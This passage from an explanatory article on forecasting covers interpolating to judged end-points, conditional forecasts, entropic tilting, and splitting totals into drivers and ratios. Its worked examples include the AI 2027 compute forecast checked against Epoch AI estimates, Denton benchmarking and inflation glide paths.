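variance at h = Var(d(h)) − w(h)² × (Var(d(H)) − t²)

Suppose the baseline's yearly shocks have a standard deviation of s = 0.15. The table shows the standard deviation of the log forecast in each case, and the 80% range around the geometric path.

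| Year | Baseline alone | End-point known exactly | End-point with t = 0.20 | 80% range with t = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 98–140 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 109–174 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 125–210 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 145–248 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 172–288 |

In percentage terms, the forecast is slightly more uncertain in year four than in year five, because the forecaster has a direct view only of year five. A good end-point reduces the uncertainty in year one only slightly, lowering the standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.14.

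A common shortcut is to draw straight lines from today's value to the ends of the year-five range. In logs, these lines give year one a standard deviation of 0.04 and a range of 112 to 124. This is too narrow because it leaves out the ordinary shocks along the way, and the range should be 98 to 140.

The path in the table is a median. The mean is higher by a factor of e raised to half the variance, which makes it 165 instead of 162 in year three. The difference matters only if someone is adding up expected costs or if the variance is much larger.

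### Weighting the judgement against the baseline

So far the judgement has replaced the baseline at H. If the two are independent sources of information, the forecaster can do better by combining them, with more weight on the one that has the smaller variance. The baseline's variance at H is v = Hs², and

weight on the judgement = v ÷ (v + t²)

In the example, v is 5 × 0.0225 = 0.1125 and t² is 0.04, so the judgement gets 74% of the weight. The combined log deviation is 0.74 × −0.511 = −0.377, which is a multiplier of 0.69. The year-five forecast becomes 255, with average growth of 20.6% a year. The combined standard deviation is 0.17, below that of either source.

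The errors of a judge and a model are rarely independent, because both rely on the same history. If their errors have covariance c, the weight on the judgement becomes (v − c) ÷ (v + t² − 2c). In this example, a correlation of 0.5 raises that weight from 74% to 92%. Correlation shifts weight towards the more precise source, because the other adds less new information.

The calculation gives the wrong answer when the judge has already seen the baseline. Suppose a planner's own view, formed without seeing the baseline, is a multiplier of 0.5 with t = 0.20. The planner then looks at the baseline, gives it the correct weight and reports 0.6, which is the right answer. An analyst who treats 0.6 as an independent opinion and applies the formula again counts the baseline twice and gets 0.67.

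Another planner might also report 0.6 after privately thinking 0.3 and losing confidence on seeing the baseline. In that case, the analyst should move further from the baseline. Both planners report the same number, so no formula based on variances alone can distinguish them. Armstrong and Collopy found that integrating judgement with statistical methods is valuable to the extent that the judgement adds relevant information. If the planner has already seen the baseline, the analyst cannot tell how much the reported figure adds. Asking for the level before showing the baseline avoids this problem.

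### Forecasts conditional on a future value

Statisticians worked out most of this for general time-series models decades ago. They call the result a conditional forecast, meaning the model's forecast for every date given a known future value or total. In *Time series forecasts and extra-model information* (1989), Pankratz dealt with field reports and outside forecasts that cover different time intervals from the model's, such as an annual figure for a quarterly model. He extended earlier methods to models with several variables.

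Guerrero and Peña (2000), in *Linear Combination of Restrictions and Forecasts in Time Series Analysis*, give a single rule that underlies many such problems. The adjusted forecast is the baseline plus a weight times the difference between the known value and the value the baseline implies. The weights come from the covariances of the model's errors, as w(h) does. Estimating missing past values is the same problem as interpolating to an end-point. For one missing value in an AR(1) series with mean zero, each neighbour gets a weight of φ ÷ (1 + φ²), the same weight that the fading-error formula above gives for h = 1 and H = 2.

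The rule can also adjust forecasts to match a known total. Guerrero used it in 1989 to forecast monthly lending by Mexico's banks when the annual total was known in advance. In a simulated example, Guerrero and Peña start with four quarterly forecasts that add up to 0.35 and require them to add up to 3. The rule adds between 0.51 and 0.77 to each quarter, with the largest additions in the second and third.

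They recommend testing whether the outside information is compatible with the baseline before combining the two. For a single end-point in logs, the test statistic is

K = (ln m)² ÷ (Hs²)

If the baseline's errors are normal, K exceeds 2.7 only 10% of the time and 3.8 only 5% of the time. With s = 0.15, the multiplier of 0.6 gives K = 2.3, so it is an unusual outcome but one that ordinary shocks could produce. With s = 0.10 it gives 5.2. The forecaster is then predicting something the baseline practically rules out. (Guerrero and Peña's own example of a suspicious total contains a slip: the K of 3.25 that they report for a total of 5 belongs to a total of 6.)

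A high K may mean that the forecaster expects a break in the trend, so it does not show that the judgement is wrong. If a break is expected, the model's past errors are a poor guide to the path as well. To deal with this, Guerrero and Peña model the break directly. In their example, the monthly growth rate of a production index will shift at the start of a year, and its average over the year is known. They add the difference between that average and the model's own to every month's growth rate, which makes the change an immediate step rather than an interpolation.

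Economists mostly use Waggoner and Zha's (1999) method, which applies to models of several economic series at once. For example, a forecaster can fix the path of interest rates and compute the model's inflation forecast given that path. *Scenario Analysis with Multivariate Bayesian Machine Learning Models* (2025) distinguishes hard constraints, where a variable follows an exact path, from soft constraints, where it stays within an interval. A soft constraint suits a ceiling, such as a limit on electricity supply.

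The same paper explains that methods in the Waggoner and Zha tradition let a future restriction affect every earlier date, while its own method works forwards and uses only the restrictions up to each date. If the only restriction is an end-point in year five, a forward-only method would leave years one to four on the baseline and then drop from 286 to 223.

Computing time used to limit such work. *Conditional Forecasts in Large Bayesian VARs with Multiple Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2024) presents a faster method for long horizons and many conditions at once. It applies the method to a model of 31 quarterly series, with restrictions on inflation, unemployment and the ten-year interest rate.

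### Reweighting simulated futures

Entropic tilting reaches a similar result without changing the model. The forecaster uses the model to simulate thousands of possible futures, then gives more weight to those consistent with the judgement. Many sets of weights would make the weighted average match the judgement, and tilting uses the set closest to equal weights.

Three simulated futures are enough to show the mechanics. The forecaster judges that the average for year five should be 300, not 350.

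| | Year two | Year five | Original weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future 1 | 140 | 200 | 33% | 51% |
| Future 2 | 170 | 350 | 33% | 31% |
| Future 3 | 200 | 500 | 33% | 18% |
| Average, original weights | 170 | 350 | | |
| Average, new weights | 160 | 300 | | |

Each simulated future gets a new weight proportional to e^(τ × year-five value), with τ chosen so that the weighted average of the year-five values is 300. Here every extra 150 units in year five multiplies the weight by 0.59. Nobody gave an opinion about year two, but its forecast falls from 170 to 160 because the futures with low values in year five also had low values in year two. The path comes from the model's simulations, so the forecaster needs no interpolation formula.

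Tallman and West (2022), in *On Entropic Tilting and Predictive Conditioning*, show that forecasters can also set targets for the median and quartiles, which many people find easier to judge than a mean and variance. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025) uses tilting for economic scenarios, whose designers often supply little more than point forecasts. Tilting finds the full distribution closest to the baseline that matches those forecasts.

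The weights also show how far the judgement conflicts with the model, usually measured by the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the small example it is 2.6 out of 3. When Tallman and West raised the three quartiles of a simulated forecast by 5%, 15% and 20%, the effective sample size fell to about 70% of the original. Raising them by 15%, 25% and 50% cut it to 17%. If the distribution is normal and only its mean moves, the remaining share is e^(−K), with K from the compatibility test. With 5,000 simulated futures, the multiplier of 0.6 leaves an effective sample size of about 490 if s = 0.15, but only 27 if s = 0.10, in which case the forecast needs a different model.

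#### Tests of tilting

Krueger and colleagues tested tilting on forecasts of the American economy from 1988 to 2013. They used a vector autoregression, which predicts several series from the recent values of all of them, and tilted its forecasts to match outside estimates for the current quarter. These estimates came from either the Survey of Professional Forecasters or specialised statistical models. They applied to the start of the forecast period, but the mathematics of spreading a judgement to other dates is the same for an end-point.

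For economic growth, tilting to the survey cut the root mean squared error by 34% in the current quarter and by 5% two quarters later. Three quarters later, the tilted forecasts were slightly worse than the model's own. The benefit lasted longer for interest rates, where tilting to a statistical estimate reduced the error by 23% two quarters after the current one and by 10% after four. Growth in one quarter is a weak guide to growth a year later, while interest rates and unemployment are persistent, so a correction at one date carries over to others. Where the covariance is low, w(h) is small, and even an excellent judgement about one date gives the forecaster little information about the others.

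They also compared matching the average alone with matching both the average and the variance. The model's unemployment forecasts for the next quarter scored 0.217 on a measure of the whole distribution, where lower is better. The best version that matched only averages scored 0.145, and the best that also matched variances scored 0.137, so most of the gain came from matching the average.

The closest test of a judged end-point is in Tallman and Zaman's *Combining Survey Long-Run Forecasts and Nowcasts with BVAR Forecasts Using Relative Entropy* (2018). They tilted a similar model to both the survey's current-quarter estimates and its long-run projections, and evaluated the forecasts for 1994 to 2016. The long-run projections improved accuracy for most variables. In forecasts of the next three years, the gains were largest for inflation and the federal funds rate, the main American policy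 rate. The inflation forecasts were competitive with simple benchmarks that larger models had struggled to match.

They also chose the date when each end-point takes effect according to how persistent the series is. If a series keeps a share ρ of its deviation from one quarter to the next, its end-point takes effect after about 1 ÷ (1 − ρ) quarters, with a minimum of five. Economic growth reached its end-point after five quarters, the federal funds rate after 11 to 15 and unemployment after 22 to 26. Setting one date for all of them could have made the fast-moving series go first to the model's long-run value and then to the survey's.

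These gains partly reflect a poor baseline. The model's long-run forecasts stayed close to the average of data going back to 1959, including the high inflation of the 1970s, and its long-run inflation forecast was about two percentage points above the survey's. Almost any informed end-point would have helped. *Bayesian VAR Forecasts, Survey Information and Structural Change in the Euro Area* (Ganics and Odendahl, 2019) also reports significantly better forecasts when a model used the ECB survey's expectations for one and two years ahead. All these tests used the pooled views of professional forecasters, so one person's end-point may deserve much less trust.

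### Ranges that are too narrow

The variance formula and the weights both depend on t, and people tend to set t too low. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from American financial executives. The executives' ranges should have contained the actual return 80% of the time but contained it 36% of the time.

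If the forecasts were otherwise unbiased and the errors normal, those ranges needed to be about 2.7 times as wide. In the running example, the same correction would raise t from 0.20 to 0.55, reduce the weight on the judgement from 74% to 27%, and raise the combined multiplier from 0.69 to 0.87. An overconfident range can therefore matter as much as the end-point. However, stock returns are unusually hard to predict, so 2.7 is not a standard correction for sales or electricity use.

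Institutions that publish judged ranges face the same difficulty. The Bank of England's fan charts, which show a spread of possible outcomes around its forecasts, rely heavily on judgement. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, reports that the Bernanke review of 2024 called the charts' conceptual foundations "weak" and recommended replacing the charts with alternative scenarios. Coroneo would keep the charts alongside scenarios, because a scenario explores one risk without showing how likely it is.

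Past errors are a better source for t than a forecaster's sense of confidence. Krueger and colleagues calculated the survey's variance from its last 20 errors. Even a variance calculated this way can be too small. For the last quarter of 2008, the survey's estimate of annualised growth was −2.9%, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, and the outcome was −6.6%.

Hardly anyone has 20 past errors for five-year end-points. A cautious default is to assume the judgement is no more precise than the baseline and set t² = Hs². The variance formula then reduces to s²h, so the ranges are as wide in percentage terms as the baseline's, and only their centre moves. The 80% range for year five would be 145 to 342, which includes growth of nearly 28% a year.

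## Forecasting a ratio that drifts

In the electric-car example, interpolation gives the ratio for each year between today and year five. On a linear path from 10% to 25%, the share of households that own an electric car rises by three percentage points a year.

| Year | Households | Share owning one | Cars | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 | 10% | 20,000 | |
| 1 | 202,000 | 13% | 26,300 | 31% |
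| 2 | 204,000 | 16% | 32,600 | 24% |
| 3 | 206,100 | 19% | 39,200 | 20% |
| 4 | 208,100 | 22% | 45,800 | 17% |
| 5 | 210,200 | 25% | 52,600 | 15% |

A geometric path would reach the same end-point with growth of 21% every year.

The forecaster could have started from car numbers instead. If these have been growing 30% a year, the trend leads to 74,300 cars in year five and 275,700 in year ten. Dividing by the number of households gives 35% and 125%. The 125% is impossible, because the ratio is the share of households that own a car, but few people would notice the problem from the number of cars alone. Anyone who prefers to adjust the total directly can still do this division as a check.

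### When splitting helps

Splitting a forecast this way works best when the driver is easy to forecast and the forecaster knows something relevant to the ratio, such as ownership rates in other districts. Splitting makes knowledge about the total harder to use. A forecaster who knows that dealers can get only 8,000 electric cars a year, for example, should apply that limit to the number of cars.

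Accuracy depends on how the errors in the two parts combine. Proportional errors in a product add up, so in logs

variance of the total = variance of the driver + variance of the ratio + 2 × their covariance

Suppose the standard deviation of the error is 0.15 for the driver and 0.20 for the ratio. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation for the total is 0.25, so splitting is more accurate than adjusting the total directly when the direct adjustment's typical error is larger than 0.25. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors raises the total's standard deviation to 0.30, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 0.18. Positive correlation is probably more common. For example, a strong local economy attracts more households to the district and lets more of them buy new cars.

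A badly measured driver can distort the end-point forecast even when it causes no error today. Suppose the district really has 220,000 households, and the count of 20,000 cars is correct. The true share today is then 9.1%, not 10%, but the errors in the driver and the ratio cancel. They no longer cancel at the end-point, because the forecaster took the 25% from other districts, where the count of households was right. The forecast for year five is therefore 52,600 when it should be 57,800.

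Each further split adds another error. If four independent factors each have a standard deviation of 0.20, the total has a standard deviation of 0.40. Splitting that far therefore makes sense mainly when the total is very uncertain, as in MacGregor's experiments.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

A prominent recent forecast of this kind is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how much computing power the leading AI company would have by the end of 2027, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

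The driver is the world's stock of AI chips, which Dean put at 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and expected to grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year. Dean got that rate by multiplying the yearly gain in chip efficiency, a factor of 1.35, by the expected yearly growth in chip output, a factor of 1.65. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited output. Dean expected capacity in both to double each year, then divided that growth factor by 1.2 because manufacturing was getting harder.

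The ratio is the leading company's share of that stock. Dean used the example of OpenAI, which had about 460,000 H100-equivalents, or 5% of the total, at the end of 2024. Dean expected rising revenue and backing from large investors to raise that share to about 20% three years later. Dean set this end-point by judgement, and there was no long record of such shares to extrapolate.

| End of | World stock | Linear share | Company's compute | Geometric share | Company's compute |
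|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million | 5% | 0.43 million | 5% | 0.43 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | 10% | 1.80 million | 7.9% | 1.43 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | 15% | 6.00 million | 12.6% | 5.04 million |
| 2027 | 100 million | 20% | 20 million | 20% | 20 million |

The linear path is 26% higher than the geometric path at the end of 2025 and 19% higher a year later. On the linear path, the company's compute grows by a factor of 4.2 in 2025 and 3.3 in each of the next two years. On the geometric path, annual growth speeds up from a factor of 3.4 to 3.5 and then 4.0, because Dean's world stock grows faster towards the end.

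Dean didn't state an interpolation rule, but a table of future training runs contains shares for the periods in between: 6%, 9%, 14%, 16% and 18%. At the midpoints of those periods, the linear path gives 5.4%, 9.2%, 13.8%, 17.1% and 19.0%. Dean's figures stay close to a straight line until late 2026 and then are about one percentage point below it.

The summary, however, describes the share as growing geometrically, by a factor of 1.5 a year, and a later passage gives 1.4. Over three years, a factor of 1.5 takes the share from 5% to 17%, and 1.4 takes it to 14%. Reaching 20% requires 1.59. Dean also gave a range of 15% to 20% for the end-point, so 1.5 is defensible, but a forecast rebuilt from the growth rates will give a smaller company than one that uses the shares.

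### Checking it against later estimates

Epoch AI has since published estimates of both parts of the ratio. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives an estimate of 1.74 million for OpenAI, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

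| End of 2025 | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock | 18 million | 20 million sold, about 16 million running |
| OpenAI's share | 10% linear, 7.9% geometric | 8.7% of chips sold, 10.9% of chips running |
| OpenAI's compute | 1.80 million linear, 1.43 million geometric | 1.74 million |

The forecast did well one year out. The linear path was 3% too high and the geometric path 18% too low, but both lie inside Epoch AI's interval, so the outcome can't show which path was right.

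Dean's forecast was accurate partly because it started too high and then grew too slowly, and the two errors offset each other. The medians in Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates add up to 6.9 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2024, well below Dean's 8.5 million. Much of the gap comes from older chips, since Dean assumed that about 2 million H100-equivalents already existed before 2023. The stock then roughly tripled in 2025, while Dean forecast that it would grow 2.1 times.

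The definition of the ratio matters more than the choice of path. Dean's stock is cumulative production, so chips sold are the closest match, and they give OpenAI a share of 8.7%. If chips take two quarters to install, only about 12 million were running and the share was 14.5%. OpenAI's starting point is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 based on the company's electricity capacity, and 506,000 based on spending. The two organisations also use different conversions to H100-equivalents, although Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the choice usually matters little.

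The leading company can also change. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 is 1.58 million, with an interval reaching 2.55 million, so OpenAI may not have been the leader. Dean assumed for illustration that it would be. A forecaster who interpolates from one company's share today to the largest share any company will have in 2027 should say so, because a change of leader can raise the largest share even if no single company's share follows the forecast path.

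Only projections are available so far for the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that computing capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6 in a year. Applied to 20 million, that rate gives about 52 million, compared with Dean's forecast of 40 million. In May, Epoch AI thought OpenAI was heading for another year of roughly fourfold growth, which would give it 7 million H100-equivalents and a share of 13%. This share again falls between the two paths. If these projections hold, Dean was about right on the ratio but too low on the driver, which usually needs less judgement.

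Dean expected the leading company to use around 10 gigawatts by December 2027. The outcome isn't known yet, but his forecast is in line with OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts for that year.

### Multiplying several ratios

To forecast individual training runs, Dean multiplied by a second ratio, the proportion of the company's compute that goes into training. For a run from July 2025 to February 2026 the calculation starts with

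18 million × 9% × 40% = 648,000 H100-equivalents

Each performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If the run achieves 30% of that for eight months, or 21 million seconds, the total is 4 × 10^27 operations, which matches Dean's table.

The company's share rises in this forecast while the training proportion falls, from 40% to 20%. Two ratios that drift in opposite directions can produce a bulge that nobody intended. In the simplest case, one ratio goes from 1 to 2 and the other from 1 to 0.5. Their product is 1 at both ends, so a forecaster would probably expect it to have no effect in between. Halfway along two linear paths, it is

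1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125

or 12.5% too high. Geometric paths avoid this, because √2 × √0.5 = 1. For any two linear paths,

product halfway = average of the two end products − (change in first ratio × change in second ratio) ÷ 4

When the ratios move in opposite directions, the last term is negative, so subtracting it puts the halfway product above the average of the end products; when they move together, the halfway product is below that average. If one ratio rises from 5% to 20% while the other falls from 40% to 20%, their product starts at 2% and ends at 4%. The halfway product is 12.5% × 30%, or 3.75%, compared with 3% on a straight line between the end products and 2.8% on a geometric path.

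Dean's own figures for the combined ratio over the five runs are 2.4%, 3.6%, 5.0%, 3.8% and 3.6%. The peak of 5.0% is mostly deliberate, because the training proportion stays near 40% until 2027 and falls only when companies in the scenario move compute into research experiments. A forecaster without such a reason for a peak should calculate and check the product at every date before publishing, or interpolate the combined ratio directly.

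### Keeping shares consistent

If several shares make up a whole, linear paths keep their sum at 100% in every period because the changes add up to zero, but geometric paths don't. For example, if three suppliers have 60%, 30% and 10% of a market and the forecaster expects 20%, 30% and 50%, the geometric paths give 34.6%, 30% and 22.4% at the halfway point, a total of 87%.

| Supplier | Today | Halfway, linear | Halfway, geometric | Geometric, rescaled | End-point |
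|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 34.6% | 39.8% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 30.0% | 34.5% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 30% | 22.4% | 25.7% | 50% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 87.0% | 100% | 100% |

The geometric shares add up to 13% less than the whole market. They fall short whenever any share changes, because the geometric path of a changing share lies below its linear path, and the linear paths add up to 100%. Dividing every share by the total fixes the sum but gives supplier B a temporary gain that the forecaster did not predict. Linear paths are usually better for a set of shares.

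Another solution is to forecast all the shares except one and give the last whatever remains. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a scenario about Europe's position in AI, does this for regions. It builds on Dean's method and forecasts about 370 gigawatts of AI computing worldwide by 2031. China has about 15% of it, Europe 5% and all other countries except the United States 11%, which leaves about 69% for the United States. The last share absorbs the errors in the others, so it makes sense to choose a large one. An error of three points hardly matters to a share of 69% but could more than halve a share of 5%.

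Sums are also worth checking in alternative scenarios. Europe 2031 has a second version in which European policy raises the continent's share to 15%. In the default version, Europe has 21 gigawatts, or 5.6% of the world total, so it gains about 9.4 points. The stated losses are around 9 points for the United States, around 1.5 for China and slightly more elsewhere, which add up to at least 10.5. Rounding may explain part of the difference, but some region's share is about a point too low.

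In the same forecast, Europe's share rises from 5% to 8% in 2028 and then falls back to 5% by 2031, because the estimate comes from a list of planned data centres. Interpolating between today's share and the 2031 share would give a flat line and miss the rise. Interpolation would also miss that China's share depends on the unit. China has about 11.5% of the world's AI computing measured in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because its chips use more power for the same amount of computing. Multiplying a stock in H100-equivalents by a share in gigawatts would overstate China's computing power by a factor of 2.3.

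### Ratios near their limits

A share can't go below zero or above 100%, but neither interpolation formula takes this into account once the forecast runs past H. Like a falling linear multiplier, a falling linear ratio eventually reaches zero, at

h = H × r(0) ÷ (r(0) − r(H))

If a training proportion falls from 40% at the end of 2026 to 20% at the end of 2027, a straight line through those points reaches zero at the end of 2028 and −20% a year later, when the spreadsheet will show a negative amount of training. A geometric path halves the proportion each year, giving 10% at the end of 2028 and 5% at the end of 2029.

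Rising ratios have the opposite problem. The logit scale deals with both limits by interpolating the odds of a share, r ÷ (1 − r), geometrically. If o(h) stands for the odds, then

o(h) = o(0) × (o(H) ÷ o(0))^(h/H) and r(h) = o(h) ÷ (1 + o(h))

The table continues each path for the leading AI company's share at the rate that took it from 5% to 20%.

| End of | Linear | Geometric | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
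| 2025 | 10% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| 2026 | 15% | 12.6% | 12.9% |
| 2027 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2029 | 30% | 50% | 41% |
| 2031 | 40% | 127% | 67% |

Up to 2027 the logit and geometric paths hardly differ, as is always the case for small shares, so the extra work of using logits gains almost nothing. By 2031 the geometric path gives an impossible share, above 100%. The logit path gives two-thirds, which is possible but still a bold forecast, because the formula keeps the share below 100% but gives no reason to expect one company to own that much of the world's AI computing.

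Near 100%, the geometric path also depends on whether the forecaster tracks the share of people who have a technology or the share who don't. If the share with it rises from 90% to 99%, the geometric midpoint is 94.4%. The share without it falls from 10% to 1%, and the geometric midpoint of that path is 3.2%, which implies that 96.8% have it. The logit scale gives 96.8% either way, but it can't handle an end-point of exactly zero or 100%, where the odds are zero or infinite.

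The ceiling on a ratio also matters when extending a measured trend. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. If that share kept rising linearly, it would reach 100% in 2032.

When a ratio stops rising, the total grows only as fast as the driver. Epoch AI illustrates this with two companies that hold 20% of the world's AI compute and expand a third faster than the world does. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. If the companies quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, their growth must slow towards a tripling once they hold nearly all of it, unless the world's chip production speeds up. A forecaster who looks only at the companies' past growth would not see this slowdown coming, which is perhaps the best argument for forecasting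 the ratio and the driver separately.

### A ratio that changes in one step

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) has a similar purpose to Epoch AI's model-count projection. Kumar and Manning projected the world's total compute for AI, multiplied it by the proportion that goes into training publicly released models, and divided the result among models of different sizes. They expected between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 165.

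Their training proportion is 40% in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They based it on Dean's allocations, but in Dean's published table the leading company's proportion keeps falling, from 30% in the first quarter of 2027 to 20% in the last. With total compute growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, the step from 40% to 30% has a marked effect on the timing.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
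| Training proportion, step | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Growth in training compute | | 4.1 times | 3.1 times | 4.1 times |
| Training proportion, linear | 40% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 30% |
| Growth in training compute | | 3.8 times | 3.7 times | 3.7 times |

Both versions reach the same end-point, but the step puts training compute 9% higher in 2026 and 10% lower in 2027 than the other version does. Kumar and Manning varied the growth rate with a standard deviation of 0.5, or about 12% of 4.1, so the simple step is good enough for forecasting the number of models in 2028. It would be a poor choice for a quarterly forecast, because compute that grows 4.1 times a year grows 42% a quarter, and cutting the training proportion by 25% on 1 January 2027 would reduce the growth in training compute to 7% for that quarter only.

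A step suits a ratio that changes by decision, such as a tax rate. In Dean's scenario, companies make such a decision when they stop large pre-training runs in 2027. Without a dated event, a gradual path is more believable.

A different choice of ratio has a much larger effect on their results. Kumar and Manning read Dean's growth of 1.5 times a year as growth in the share of the world's AI chips that anybody uses for AI work, so they applied the combined rate of 3.4 times a year to the whole world. In Dean's published forecast, 1.5 is the growth in the leading company's share, and the world's stock grows only 2.25 times a year. (Kumar and Manning cite a 2024 version, which may have been worded differently.) Their figure of 4.1 is a weighted average of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3, with three times as much weight on the 3.4. Replacing the 3.4 with 2.25 gives 3.3, and over four years the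 difference compounds to a factor of 2.6.

A share cannot exceed 100%, and checking the growth rate against that limit would have raised a doubt. Anything that grows by a factor of 1.5 each year for four years ends up about five times as large, so the proportion of AI chips in use for AI would have had to start below 20%. That is hard to believe, since companies buy these chips to use for AI.

### How national accountants smooth the steps

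Statistical offices routinely face the step problem. They have detailed annual figures for an industry's output, from large surveys and tax records, and a rougher quarterly indicator (the driver, in the terms used here), such as a sample of firms' turnover. The benchmark-to-indicator ratio is the annual figure divided by the indicator's total for the year. It drifts, for instance because the sample misses new firms. The accountants need quarterly figures that follow the indicator and still add up to the annual totals.

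Suppose the indicator is 100 in every quarter for two years, while the annual figures are 400 and 440. The ratios are then 1.00 and 1.10. Multiplying each quarter by its year's ratio gives 100 for every quarter of the first year and 110 for every quarter of the second. Output appears to jump 10% between December and January, although the indicator did not change.

Simple interpolation removes the jump, but the quarters no longer add up to the annual totals. If the ratio rises in a straight line from 1.00 in the middle of year one to 1.10 in the middle of year two, and is flat before and after, the quarters add up to 405 in year one and 435 in year two.

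The economist Frank Denton published the standard solution in 1971. Write x(t) for the quarterly figure and I(t) for the indicator. In its proportional form, Denton's method chooses the figures that minimise

the sum over all quarters of [x(t) ÷ I(t) − x(t − 1) ÷ I(t − 1)]²

while requiring each year's quarters to add up to the annual figure. It makes the quarterly ratio change as little as possible from one quarter to the next, and squaring penalises one big change more than several small ones. The results below leave out a starting condition in Denton's original, which later users dropped because it distorted the first few quarters.

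| Quarter | Indicator | One ratio per year | Denton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, Q1 | 100 | 100 | 97.7 |
| Year 1, Q2 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 |
| Year 1, Q3 | 100 | 100 | 100.5 |
| Year 1, Q4 | 100 | 100 | 103.2 |
| Year 2, Q1 | 100 | 110 | 106.8 |
| Year 2, Q2 | 100 | 110 | 109.5 |
| Year 2, Q3 | 100 | 110 | 111.4 |
| Year 2, Q4 | 100 | 110 | 112.3 |

The largest quarterly rise is now 3.5%, and the years still total 400 and 440. But the smoothing moves some growth into year one, when it may not have happened. If the ratio rose because the office redesigned its survey in January, the jump is real and the ratio should include it.

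The same method suits a forecaster who has judged a ratio's annual averages and needs quarterly figures. Statistical offices also have to extrapolate past their last benchmark, because annual data arrive late. Without a benchmark for year three, Denton's method holds the ratio at its final quarterly value, which gives 112.3 for every quarter of that year and an annual ratio of 1.12. An accountant who thinks the drift has ended and that year three will average 1.10 again can add 440 as a provisional annual total. The four quarters of year three are then 110.8, 110.1, 109.7 and 109.5, and the last quarter of year two falls from 112.3 to 111.6.

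## Judged end-points in economic forecasts

The best evidence for interpolating to a judged end-point comes from inflation forecasts. The forecaster estimates inflation in the current quarter, takes a long-run rate from a survey of professional economists, and draws a smooth path between the two. Faust and Wright (2013), in *Forecasting Inflation*, compared this "glide path" with a large set of older and newer methods. The surveys' own forecasts beat those of the statistical models, often by a wide margin. The glide path needs only two numbers but was competitive with the surveys, so it did about as well as the models or better.

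### How the glide path works

The current and long-run inflation rates both involve judgement. Official figures appear after the quarter ends, so forecasters estimate the current quarter's inflation from what they already know, such as fuel prices. Economists call this estimate a nowcast. The long-run rate usually comes from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly American survey that includes a question about average inflation over the next ten years.

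Inflation is already a rate, so the forecaster interpolates it directly, as with a drifting ratio, and needs no multiplier. One way is a straight line. Another is to let the gap between current and long-run inflation shrink by the same percentage each quarter:

forecast inflation at h = long-run rate + ρ^h × (current inflation − long-run rate)

Here ρ is the share of the gap that survives each quarter. Suppose inflation is 4% now and the surveyed long-run rate is 2%.

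| Quarters ahead | Straight line over two years | Gap shrinks by 30% a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| 8 | 2.0% | 2.1% |

The two paths end at nearly the same inflation rate, but prices rise by 5.8% over the two years on the first and 5.2% on the second. Someone setting wages or pensions cares more about the total rise than the final rate.

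### Other tests of the surveys

Earlier work also favoured judgement. *Do macro variables, asset markets, or surveys forecast inflation better* compared surveys with statistical forecasts based on past inflation, economic activity or interest rates. The surveys were more accurate, and combining them with the statistical forecasts improved them little.

*Predicting Inflation* (2010) reports less favourable results. The survey's median forecast beat a simple no-change forecast for the current quarter. But two to five quarters ahead, a no-change forecast expressed as a range of probabilities was at least as good as the survey, even after a statistical correction to the survey's forecasts.

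These results conflict less than they seem to. If inflation is 2.2% and the long-run rate is 2%, a glide path and a no-change forecast never differ by more than 0.2 points, and which one is more accurate will depend on ordinary quarterly noise. Calm periods therefore provide little evidence about the value of the end-point. They also make it hard to distinguish between forecasters by accuracy. Chudik and Martínez García found that private forecasts of American inflation before the pandemic were on average about as accurate as those of the Federal Reserve's staff.

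A later test covered American consumer prices from 1999 to 2019 and gave each method only the data available at the time. The benchmark predicted the gap between inflation and the ten-year rate expected in surveys, then added that rate back. It therefore already contained a judged end-point, and the test measured whether anything else improved the forecasts.

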